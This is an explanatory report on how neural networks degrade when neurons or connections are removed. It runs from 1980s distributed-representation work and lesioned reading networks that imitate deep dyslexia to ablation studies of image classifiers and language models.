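# Graceful degradation in neural networks: whether removing neurons weakens everything a little or takes away particular abilities

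## What graceful degradation means and how it is tested

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. Graceful degradation is a gradual decline in a system's performance as its parts fail. Ordinary software mostly doesn't degrade this way, since one missing instruction can stop a whole program. Neural networks have had a reputation for graceful degradation since the 1980s.

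That reputation depends on whether deleting one neuron from a trained network makes it slightly worse at everything or removes one particular thing, such as the meaning of one word, and leaves the rest intact.

The classic answer comes from parallel distributed processing, a research programme that modelled human thought with networks of this kind. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared two ways of storing knowledge. In a local representation, one unit stands for one concept, so removing the unit removes the concept. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart trained a small distributed network to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. It had 30 units for the letters, 30 for features of meaning, and 20 in between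 that each responded to a set of words. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one of the middle units typically caused "a slight rise in the error rate for several different words", and no single word disappeared.

Removing a middle unit made errors a little more frequent, but many were complete substitutions. In 10,000 tests with a middle unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of some other word.

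The 1986 claim was also narrower than its later reputation suggests. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules to represent very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed codes inside each module. They described this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". On that view, losing a whole module should remove a whole ability, and only damage within a module should weaken all its contents slightly.

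The same group also used "graceful degradation" in a second sense, to mean tolerance of bad inputs. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described a memory network that, given a partly wrong description of a person, still tended to retrieve the person who fitted best. But the network had only one unit for each person, and deleting that unit would have cut the person's name off from everything else the network stored about them. Tolerance of noisy inputs is therefore poor evidence for tolerance of damage, and this report is concerned only with damage.

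By 1990 the idea was common enough that *The Devil and the Network*, by Biswas and Venkatesh, treated it as a "folk theorem": "Computation in neural networks is not substantially affected by damage to network components." The paper added that this is "manifestly not true in general". It gave the counterexample of a network with grandmother cells, each of which is the only neuron representing a particular thing, such as one's grandmother.

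They did prove a restricted version. Take a memory network of n neurons, all linked to one another, that stores patterns in the strengths of the links. Cut links at random, so that each survives with probability p. The number of patterns that the network can hold, and still restore from copies in which a fraction ρ of the entries is wrong, is then about

(1 − 2ρ)² · pn / (2 log pn²),

with natural logarithms. The formula holds in the limit of large networks, but it gives a feel for the size of the effect. For 1,000 neurons and error-free copies it yields about 36 patterns with every link intact and about 19 with half of them cut. Catastrophic failure comes only when each neuron keeps fewer than roughly log n of its links, which is about 7 out of 1,000. The theorem concerns random cuts to links, and it counts how many memories fit. Which memories an overfull network would lose first is a different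 matter, and the theorem is silent on it.

### Neurons in a language model

Large language models are much bigger than these networks and have a different layout, called a transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

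Every layer adds to this sum in two steps. The attention heads first read information from one token's stream and write it into another's. The MLP block then handles each token separately. It feeds the token's stream into a row of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds their weighted outputs back to the stream. For a language model, "neuron" means one of these hidden units unless stated otherwise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models with two to four billion weights, each with between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

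The layout gives one reason to expect mild damage. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so deleting one neuron removes one term from a very long sum, and the next layer receives the rest unchanged. How much that term matters depends on how later layers use it and how the model represents its concepts.

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the word "distributed" covers two strategies, composition and superposition. For sixteen objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours, a local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square" together. The densest code uses only four neurons and gives each object an arbitrary pattern across them, since four on/off neurons have sixteen possible patterns.

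Removing one neuron affects the three codes differently. The local code loses green squares when its neuron for green squares is removed. The compositional code loses the colour of every green object when its neuron for green is removed, but it keeps all the shapes. With one neuron removed from the densest code, the sixteen objects fall into eight pairs, and the network can no longer tell apart the two objects in each pair. So even a distributed code can lose one specific thing if it represents objects as combinations of meaningful parts.

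Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is its standard statement. The hypothesis would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Networks can store concepts this way only if few are active at once, because active concepts interfere with each other. The hypothesis remains contested, and in 2026 researchers disputed what it implies for a model with most of its neurons switched off.

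### A worked example

A simple example shows how deleting neurons affects a dense code. Each of 1,000 concepts has a random pattern of +1 and −1 over 100 neurons. The readout compares the network's activity with all 1,000 patterns and picks the concept whose pattern matches on the most neurons. When only n neurons are left, the correct pattern still matches on all n, so the readout can fail only if another concept has the same pattern on those neurons. Two random patterns match on one neuron with probability 1/2 and on all n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 999 other concepts, the chance that at least one matches a given concept on all n neurons is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)⁹⁹⁹.

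A local code for the same concepts needs 1,000 neurons, ten times as many, and loses one concept with each deletion.

| Share of neurons removed | Dense code: neurons left | Dense code: concepts with an identical rival | Local code: concepts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | practically none | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 0.1% | 80% |
| 85% | 15 | 3% | 85% |
| 90% | 10 | 62% | 90% |
| 95% | 5 | practically all | 95% |

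The dense code is far more robust than the local code, but "graceful" describes its decline poorly, because the first eighty deletions do almost nothing and the next fifteen destroy the memory. The local code declines in a straight line, losing whole concepts one after another, which a distributed network would avoid according to the 1986 argument.

A more realistic example adds a random error to each neuron's output, with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the signal. Other concepts active at the same moment could cause such errors. Concepts in this example also differ in strength, perhaps because some were more frequent in training. A strong concept sets its neurons to +1 and −1, and a weak one sets them to +0.5 and −0.5. The readout now scores each stored pattern by summing its match with the noisy activity across neurons, then picks the pattern with the highest score.

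Success depends on how far the correct concept's score stands above the scatter of the wrong ones. With all 100 neurons in place, a strong concept scores on average 7.1 standard deviations above the wrong concepts, and a weak one 4.5. The best of 999 random wrong concepts usually reaches a little over 3, so both correct concepts usually score highest, the weak one roughly nine times in ten. Deleting 50 neurons at random shrinks both margins by 29%, to 5.0 and 3.2. The strong concept still scores highest more than 99% of the time, but the weak one is now level with the best wrong concept and scores highest about half the time.

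The damage in this example is perfectly even, and no neuron belongs to one concept more than to the other. But a test would still find one concept intact and the other badly impaired. So if a damaged model fails on rare words but still handles common ones, this does not prove that the rare words had their own neurons.

### Four outcomes, and the choices behind them

Damaging a network can have four outcomes. In the first, nothing visibly changes. In even erosion, every ability becomes a little weaker. In selective loss, one concept or ability disappears and the rest largely stays. In general collapse, a small amount of damage destroys all of the model's abilities together. A single network can show several of these outcomes, depending on what the experimenter removes and how they measure the effect.

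If removing a neuron changes nothing, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the neuron does nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting either node to zero on its own never changes the output, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither does anything. But with both at zero, the output is wrong whenever X is 1. Large networks contain many such redundant routes, and some compensate actively when a part is removed.

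Average scores can hide the effects of a deletion as much as redundancy does. Suppose a model knows 100 facts, and its score on a test of them falls from 100% to 99% after a deletion. It may have lost one fact entirely, or it may now get every fact wrong one time in a hundred, and the average would be the same. Similarly, the 1986 network made 140 errors, a rate of 1.4% over 20 words, but it would have had the same error rate if it had failed on one word 28% of the time and never on the others. The evidence for the 1986 claim is that the errors fell on several words, which can only be seen by scoring each word separately. Many studies of language models report only average accuracy on a benchmark, or perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These measures are good for detecting collapse but of little use for distinguishing a slight weakening of every ability from the loss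 of particular ones.

The result also depends on how the neurons are chosen. Random removal imitates hardware faults and shows the effect of losing a typical neuron. Targeted removal starts with a search for the neurons that matter most for some task. In the example of the 1,000 patterns, any two concepts differ on about 50 of the 100 neurons. Deleting exactly those 50 makes the two concepts identical but leaves all the others distinct, whereas deleting 80 neurons at random leaves almost all the concepts distinct. Targeted damage can therefore cause a selective loss even in a fully distributed code.

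The gap between random and targeted removal is also wide in real models. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, random removal had to approach 10% of all neurons, including units in the attention heads, before accuracy on four benchmarks fell to zero. Removing a far smaller set of chosen "keystone" neurons did comparable harm. Even the figure for random removal is far below the 80% that the dense code withstood. A language model's task is much harder than a single lookup in a table of patterns, since it has to compute through dozens of layers, each working on the altered output of the one before.

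### What to put in a neuron's place

"Removing" a neuron from a running network means replacing its output with another number. Researchers call this ablation, or a lesion when they are comparing it to brain damage. Pruning is the permanent removal of weights, neurons or larger parts, usually to make a model smaller or faster. The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement number. In the two-node example, fixing A at 0 doesn't affect the output, but fixing A at 1 makes the output wrong whenever X is 0.

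Zero ablation sets a neuron's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a body of text. Resample ablation uses the neuron's value on another, randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on an input that differs only in the relevant detail. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), zero is an arbitrary point that can push a model well outside its normal range of activity. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to that range, but they remove only the information that varies between inputs and leave in place whatever the neuron contributes equally to every input.

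Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. To isolate the effect of deletion, they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary hands something to a person whom the model has to name. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the damage that zero caused and 33.0% of the damage that the mean caused. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the substitute, rather than from deletion. The measurements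 cover whole heads and blocks, and single neurons may well behave differently.

Zero ablation does not always exaggerate the damage. In networks trained to classify small images, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found it significantly less damaging than mean ablation. A plausible reason is that units in such networks are often inactive, so zero is a normal input for the layers above and a constant average is not. Careful studies repeat their main result with more than one substitute value. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation, and the selective losses in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) appeared under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation.

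### Controls and false positives

Removing enough of any network lowers its performance, whatever the removed parts did. Showing that certain neurons serve a particular task therefore requires comparing them with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Li and Subramani compared the set they were testing with random sets of the same size and mix of component types, and counted only the damage beyond what the random sets caused. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) also matched the size of the change. It shifted the outputs of neurons selected for one language, and as a control shifted those of random neurons in the same layers by the same relative distance. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons did about 1% as much damage as shifting the selected ones, and it harmed the target language and the others equally.

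Removing random parts as a control shows that the chosen parts matter, but only tests on other tasks can show whether they matter for one task in particular. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani located the attention heads and MLP blocks most important for each task and switched them off. On most tasks, this did more harm than switching off random sets. But when they selected the parts with one standard method, removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Testing each set only on its own task would have made the heads and blocks look specialised. Sets of single neurons were far more specific to their tasks. Neuropsychologists set a stricter standard called a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B while another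 does the reverse. Researchers have looked for this pattern in small networks as well as in patients.

The last hazard is chance. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. They found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass. The same problem arises on a larger scale in a language model. If researchers test 300,000 neurons one by one at the usual 5% level, about 15,000 will seem to matter for a task even if none does.

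Correction for multiple tests removes the crudest of these errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for a harder test, which compares the trained network with one of the same design whose weights are random. One of its experiments trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with randomly reset weights.

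The same arithmetic works for ablation. Researchers remove the chosen neurons, then remove B random sets of the same size and count how many of those sets do at least as much damage. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B + 1. It is an upper limit on how often a set with no special role would look this important by luck. If none of 100 random sets does as much damage, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The damage has to be measured on fresh examples, because neurons chosen for their effect on one set of questions will look important on those questions even if they have no special role. Li and Subramani selected their neurons on 1,000 examples per task and measured the losses on 200 others.

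## A reading network damaged to imitate dyslexia

With one of its middle units removed, the 1986 word network rarely made errors, but in more than half of them it produced the complete meaning of a wrong word. Plaut and Shallice point out in *Deep dyslexia* (1993) that these wrong words resembled the right word in spelling, meaning or both more often than expected by chance. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make the same kinds of mistake. They may read RIVER aloud as "ocean", a semantic error, or SCANDAL as "sandals", a visual one. Almost all patients who make semantic errors also make visual errors, and most explanations of this had to assume damage in several places at once.

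In 1991 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that damaging a small network in a single place is enough to cause both kinds of error. Their study was one of the first to damage a trained network to imitate patients. Researchers now also use this method to compare language models with people who have had strokes.

### The network and its attractors

The network turned spellings into meanings. Its vocabulary was 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories: animals, body parts, foods, indoor objects and outdoor objects. Each of 28 input units stood for one letter in one position, such as C at the start. These fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 meaning units. Each meaning unit stood for one feature, such as "has legs" or "found on farms", and a typical word had about 15 features. Another 60 "clean-up" units received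 signals from the meaning units and sent signals back. Hinton and Shallice included a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, which left about 3,300 in all.

For each word presented, every unit updated its activity seven times. The letters first produced a rough pattern of features by the direct route through the intermediate units. The loop between the meaning units and the clean-up units then corrected this pattern over the remaining updates. After about 1,000 training passes through the word list, every feature ended within 0.1 of its correct value.

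By then the 40 correct meanings had become attractors. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network moves towards from any similar pattern and then stays in. All the starting patterns that lead to the same attractor form its basin. The direct route therefore doesn't have to produce the exact meaning of CAT, because the loop turns any pattern in that meaning's basin into the correct one.

### What the damaged network got wrong

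Hinton and Shallice damaged the network by removing random units from a layer, cutting random connections between two layers, or adding random noise to the weights. They made each lesion ten times, with new random choices each time, and tested the network on all 40 words after each one.

A damaged network rarely produced any word's features exactly, so they needed a rule for what counted as an answer. They treated the 68 activities as an arrow in 68-dimensional space and took the cosine of the angle between it and the arrow for each known word. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if the patterns have no active feature in common. The best-matching word counted as the answer if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than any other word's. Otherwise they recorded no answer. This rule is fairly lenient. If a word has 15 features and the network fully activates k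 of them and nothing else, the cosine is √(k/15), so ten features are enough (0.82) if no other word comes close, but nine are not (0.77).

An error counted as visual if the network's response shared at least one letter with the word it was shown, and as semantic if the two words came from the same category. For CAT, "cot" is a visual error, "dog" is a semantic one, "rat" is both and "mug" is neither. Lesions produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than random guessing would have, except in the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, where damage impaired the network least.

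Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the network and recorded the mix of errors. They averaged their figures over lesions that left 15% to 85% of answers correct.

| Connections cut | Wrong words, share of all trials | Visual only | Visual and semantic | Semantic only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 3.8% | 30.3% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 2.2% | 8.1% | 46.5% | 41.9% | 3.5% |
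| Clean-up to meaning units | 1.0% | 6.1% | 61.2% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Random guessing | – | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

Fewer than one in ten of the network's errors were unrelated to the right word, compared with more than half expected from random guessing. The figures for the clean-up connections rest on only about 50 errors, because the network usually gave no answer when it failed. With 30% of the connections from the letters cut, the rebuilt network was right 38.1% of the time, gave a wrong word 5.0% of the time and gave no answer the other 57% of the time. Patients with deep dyslexia generally produce many more wrong words than that.

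Even when the damaged network gave no answer, it often kept some information about the word's meaning. When Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the original network still identified 40% of the words correctly and gave no answer for the rest. In 91.7% of those failures, the pattern was closer to the correct category than to any other, compared with 20% by chance. In 87.5%, it was closer to the right word than to any other word in that category, compared with 12.5% by chance. A moderate loss of precision counted as a complete failure because it left the pattern short of the pass mark of 0.8.

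One lesion also appeared to spare a whole category, food words. After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network got 75% of food words right but no more than 34% of any other category. No other lesion had this effect, and neither did the same lesion in a second copy of the network that Hinton and Shallice had trained from different random starting weights, so the resistance of food words was an accident of one training run. A neuropsychologist who saw the same pattern in a patient might have concluded that food words have their own store.

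### Why the errors resemble the right answer

CAT and COT share two of their three letters, so they send similar signals to the intermediate units, which then produce similar rough patterns of features. Their meanings are very different, though, and networks have difficulty producing very different outputs from such similar inputs in one step. Training solved this by shaping the basins so that the boundary between two of them runs between the two rough patterns. The loop then carries one pattern to the meaning of CAT and the other to the meaning of COT.

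Damage to the direct route moves the starting pattern, and damage to the loop moves the boundaries between basins. With either kind of damage, a pattern that used to lie just inside the basin of CAT can end up in a neighbouring one. COT is a neighbour because its rough pattern starts nearby, and DOG because its attractor is nearby. Reaching an unrelated word such as MUG usually takes a much larger shift, and Plaut and Shallice found that the proportion of unrelated errors rose as the damage became more severe.

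The same account explains why the location of the damage changed the mix of errors but never produced only one kind. Spelling has the most influence near the letters, so damage there caused more visual errors, while later damage caused more semantic ones. But lesions confined to the clean-up loop still caused some visual errors, because the loop keeps CAT and COT apart.

Once a pattern lands in the wrong basin, the loop completes the wrong meaning as thoroughly as it would have completed the right one. After damage, networks with stronger attractors should therefore give more right answers but also more wrong ones, with fewer blanks, so the failures that remain can look like ordinary answers. Plaut and Shallice compared two designs with about the same number of connections. One had fewer units but full connections between layers, which gave it stronger attractors. With 30% of the connections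 from the letters cut, it was right 38.1% of the time and gave a wrong word 31.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% and 11.8% for the design with more units and sparser connections.

According to *Attractor dynamics in word recognition*, an intact network of this type also makes both visual and semantic errors when its input is degraded, as do healthy people when they try to recognise degraded words. The mix of errors reflects how the network settles on a meaning, and a lesion is one of several things that can disturb that process.

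### Concrete and abstract words

The results so far fit the 1986 picture fairly well, because random damage impairs the reading of many words and the wrong answers resemble the right ones. A double dissociation, in which two lesions have opposite selective effects, is harder to reconcile with that picture.

A patient with deep dyslexia, known as PW, read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, did better on abstract words, reading 55% of them correctly and 36% of concrete ones. The traditional conclusion is that separate parts of the brain handle the two kinds of word, and that each patient had damage to a different part.

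Plaut and Shallice obtained a similar pattern from a network that had no such parts. They trained it on 20 pairs of words that differ by one letter, each with one concrete and one abstract word, such as ROPE and ROLE or TART and TACT. Following the idea that people can say more about a rope than about a role, they gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features out of 98 and the abstract words an average of 4.7. The network again had a direct route from letters to meaning, with ten intermediate units, and a clean-up loop, with ten clean-up units. A second network turned the meaning into a pronunciation, so the results no longer depended on the cosine rule. They made 50 random lesions at each location and severity.

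| Connections cut | Share cut | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Damage to the direct route hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up loop hurt concrete words more. Both lesions hurt both kinds of word, so the difference is one of degree, as it was in the patients. One lesion being worse overall can't explain this pattern, because concrete words did better after a 20% cut near the letters than after a 70% cut in the loop (52.7% against 28.4%), while abstract words did worse (25.4% against 42.7%).

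Plaut and Shallice trace the effect to the number of features. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which send strong signals to the clean-up units and drive them close to 0 or 1. The loop can then correct the errors caused by damage to the direct route. An abstract word activates few meaning units, which leaves many clean-up units near the uninformative middle value of 0.5. The network therefore relies mainly on the direct route to read abstract words, so it reads them poorly when that route is damaged but can often still read them without the loop. The activity of the clean-up units in the intact network supports this account. Plaut and Shallice had also expected abstract words to be better organised by meaning than concrete words before the loop took effect, but they found the opposite.

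Plaut examined this case in more detail in a 1995 paper, *Double dissociation without modularity*. Every word in the network used both routes, and neither route stored one kind of word. The routes did have different jobs, though, and the two kinds of word relied on those jobs to different extents. Standard neuropsychological reasoning would take the result as evidence of separate modules for the two kinds of word, as *Commentary on Thomas* notes. A selective loss can therefore reflect a real division of labour in a network and still mislead researchers about what is divided. The result shows that a double dissociation does not require separate stores. Because Plaut and Shallice chose the feature counts by hand, it does not establish whether the brain produces one in this way.

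### Larger networks

Also in 1995, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater published a study that seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that double dissociations in small networks disappeared when the networks were made larger and spread their knowledge over more units. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria restates the argument with new simulations and replies to Plaut.

The simulations used networks with a single layer of hidden units between input and output. Most items followed a consistent rule, like the "int" in "tint" and "mint", but a few were exceptions, like "pint". Regular items reinforced one another during training, so the network learned them sooner and more securely than exceptions. Frequent items also had an advantage over rare ones. As Bullinaria removed more connections, the items the network had learned first generally failed last.

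An output unit that should be on counts as correct if its activity is above 0.9, which requires a total input of at least 2.2. In a large network, removing a random share of the hidden units reduces this total in proportion. Suppose the total is 5 for a well-learned item and 3 for a poorly learned one. The poorly learned item fails once 27% of the units are gone, and the well-learned one only after 56%. Between those points, only the poorly learned item is wrong. Uniform damage can therefore look like a selective loss, as it did with the strong and weak concepts in the earlier worked example, but here the poorly learned items always fail first.

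Small networks behaved less predictably. Bullinaria divided the signal each hidden unit sent to an output by the total of all such signals. This ratio was very seldom above 1 with 100 hidden units but often above 1 with 30, which is possible only if large positive and negative signals nearly cancel out. Losing one unit can then swing the output far in either direction. One lesion may happen to destroy regular items and the next may destroy exceptions, because single units are in effect acting as modules. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding this may require tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for the task.

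This is a strong objection to double dissociations from very small networks, but it does not invalidate Plaut's. Bullinaria accepts both the result and its explanation, and disagrees only about whether the two routes should be called modules. Damaging one layer at random is also a different experiment from damaging one of two routes with different jobs. Adding units would make each unit less important, but there is no obvious reason it would make concrete and abstract words depend equally on the clean-up loop. Plaut and Shallice also report similar results from a second version of their network, which had 40 intermediate and 40 clean-up units instead of ten of each.

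Bullinaria restored the double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units and no separate routes. This required exceptions to appear about 30 times as often in training as regular items, so that frequency favored the exceptions while regularity favored the regular items. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly exceptions. At certain amounts of damage, removing units and removing connections had opposite effects, with one harming mostly regular items and the other mostly exceptions. The balance is delicate, but something like it exists in language, where irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

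Selecting extreme cases can create the same impression without any such balance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with one route and one mechanism whose apparent double dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who makes enough random lesions and reports the most extreme results will find some in each direction. Studies of patients have a similar problem, because the best-known cases are the ones with the clearest deficits. Chater later concluded that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case together with other evidence.

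### The kind of damage and the training data

These early studies found that the method of damaging a network made little difference. Plaut and Shallice got equivalent results from cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights, and Bullinaria and Chater reported much the same for their networks. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tested whether this held for two later models, one of routine actions and one of knowledge about objects.

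Botvinick and Plaut's action model makes tea in 20 steps or coffee in 37. At each step it receives a description of what a simulated eye sees and a simulated hand holds, and chooses the next action. Context units carry information about the task from one step to the next. Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies and damaged them in five ways: adding noise to the activity of the context units, adding noise to the weights, cutting connections, removing units, and scaling down all weights uniformly.

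The first four kinds of damage had the same effects. Mistakes clustered between subtasks, such as after adding the sugar. In moderately damaged networks, most mistakes in making coffee were skipped subtasks, and most in making tea were added subtasks that didn't belong. The two drinks share many steps, but only coffee takes cream. A network that switched from the coffee routine to the tea routine skipped the cream, and one that switched the other way put cream in the tea. Like the reading network, it replaced the correct response with a similar one it had already learned. A network trained on more tasks would probably make a different mix of mistakes.

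Scaling, which weakened every connection by the same proportion, was the exception. It was the most uniform kind of damage but caused the most abrupt decline. The network made no errors in coffee-making until the weights fell below 88% of their original size, and none in tea-making until they fell below 49%. Below those points, it left out subtasks.

The kind of damage mattered much more in the second model, the hub-and-spoke model of semantic memory (general knowledge about things and words). Separate groups of units represent an object's name, its appearance and facts about it, and all of them connect to a central hub that combines the information. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used the model to explain why people with semantic dementia, a progressive disease, tend to lose knowledge of all kinds of object, while people with brain damage from herpes encephalitis often have particular trouble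 with living things. In the model, cutting connections had produced the general loss, and adding noise to the weights had produced the selective one.

Guest and colleagues repeated the experiment with two training sets of 48 objects each. One came with the model's software, and they generated the other from a template in the original description of the model. Both sets included birds, mammals, and artefacts such as tools and vehicles. They trained 20 networks on each set. After damaging the networks, they gave them an object's visual features and checked whether they produced its name.

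| Damage | Software's training set | Training set from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Connections cut | No clear difference | Artefacts worse |
| Noise added to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, by less |
| Hub units removed | Animals slightly worse | Artefacts slightly worse |
| All weights scaled down | Animals worse | Artefacts worse |

Training on the software's set reproduced the earlier finding. With the other set, cutting connections hurt artefacts more, a pattern also seen in some patients with damage further back in the brain. When Guest and colleagues drew 20 versions of that second set from the template, the results for cut connections and noise generally held, but the effects of removing units and scaling weights varied too much to have a clear direction.

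In both training sets, animals had more features than artefacts and resembled one another more closely than artefacts did. Guest and colleagues found that these two properties have opposite effects on how well a network can still name an object after connections are cut, so a small change in either can decide which category suffers more. The sets differed most clearly in the number of features per animal, which was about 42 in the software's set and 36 in the other. When Guest and colleagues raised the number in the other set to match, the networks behaved as they had with the software's set.

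## Deleting single units from image classifiers

Hinton and Shallice's reading network had 196 units and was trained to read 40 words. By 2018, image classifiers had thousands of units and were trained on more than a million photographs. That year, two groups of researchers deleted such units one at a time and reached conclusions that seemed incompatible, but both results have held up because the groups measured different things. A group at DeepMind found that units responding mainly to one class of image, such as cats, mattered no more than other units. A group based mostly at MIT found that deleting a single unit could lower accuracy on one class by as much as 50 percentage points.

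### Random deletion and memorisation

In the DeepMind study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and three colleagues deleted units from three networks. A small network with two hidden layers recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer one sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one sorted photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The last two were convolutional networks, in which a unit is a pattern detector applied at every position in the image, so deleting a unit removes the whole map of its responses. They deleted units by setting them to zero, either singly or in growing groups picked at random, and repeated the growing deletions in ten different orders.

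They first compared networks that had learned general rules with networks that had memorised. They forced networks to memorise by shuffling some or all of the training labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". No rule connects shuffled labels to pictures, so a network can get them right only by storing each one. Such a network fails on new images, so they measured accuracy on the training images.

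The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels as more units were deleted, and they were also more affected by random noise added to the units. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a rule does, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network depends on.

Morcos and colleagues also found this pattern without shuffling any labels. They trained 200 networks of one design on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks with varied training settings, tolerance of deletion and accuracy on new images had a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Training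 can therefore make networks with the same layout differ a good deal in how gracefully they degrade.

### "Cat neurons"

Morcos and colleagues then looked at which units mattered most. They gave each unit a class selectivity index,

(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit with an average of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

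If networks stored classes in dedicated units, deleting the most selective units should do the most harm. In the digit network, selectivity hardly predicted the harm (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, deleting more selective units tended to do less harm (−0.43), mainly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective units was no more harmful than deleting others. In a summary for a general audience, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" are easier to interpret than confusing neurons but no more important. According to the full study, research focused on highly selective units might be misleading. The study tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

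### Losses that the average hides

Morcos and colleagues had measured a unit's importance by the network's performance on all test images together. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each and gets 80% of every class right, and deleting a unit makes it fail on every image of one class. Its correct answers fall from 40,000 to 39,960 out of 50,000, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 79.92%. Testing it on a different 50,000 images would typically change the score by more than that. The classifier would have to lose 12 or 13 classes completely for its accuracy to fall by one point. Average scores can similarly hide the classes that a compressed model has lost.

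In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted single units from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, and scored every class separately. They had trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Deleting an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over all the scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. An average fall of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a net loss of roughly 73 points when the classes are added together, and these two classes account for about half of it.

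Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. No single deletion in the layers studied lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, deleting that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one scene class by more than ten points.

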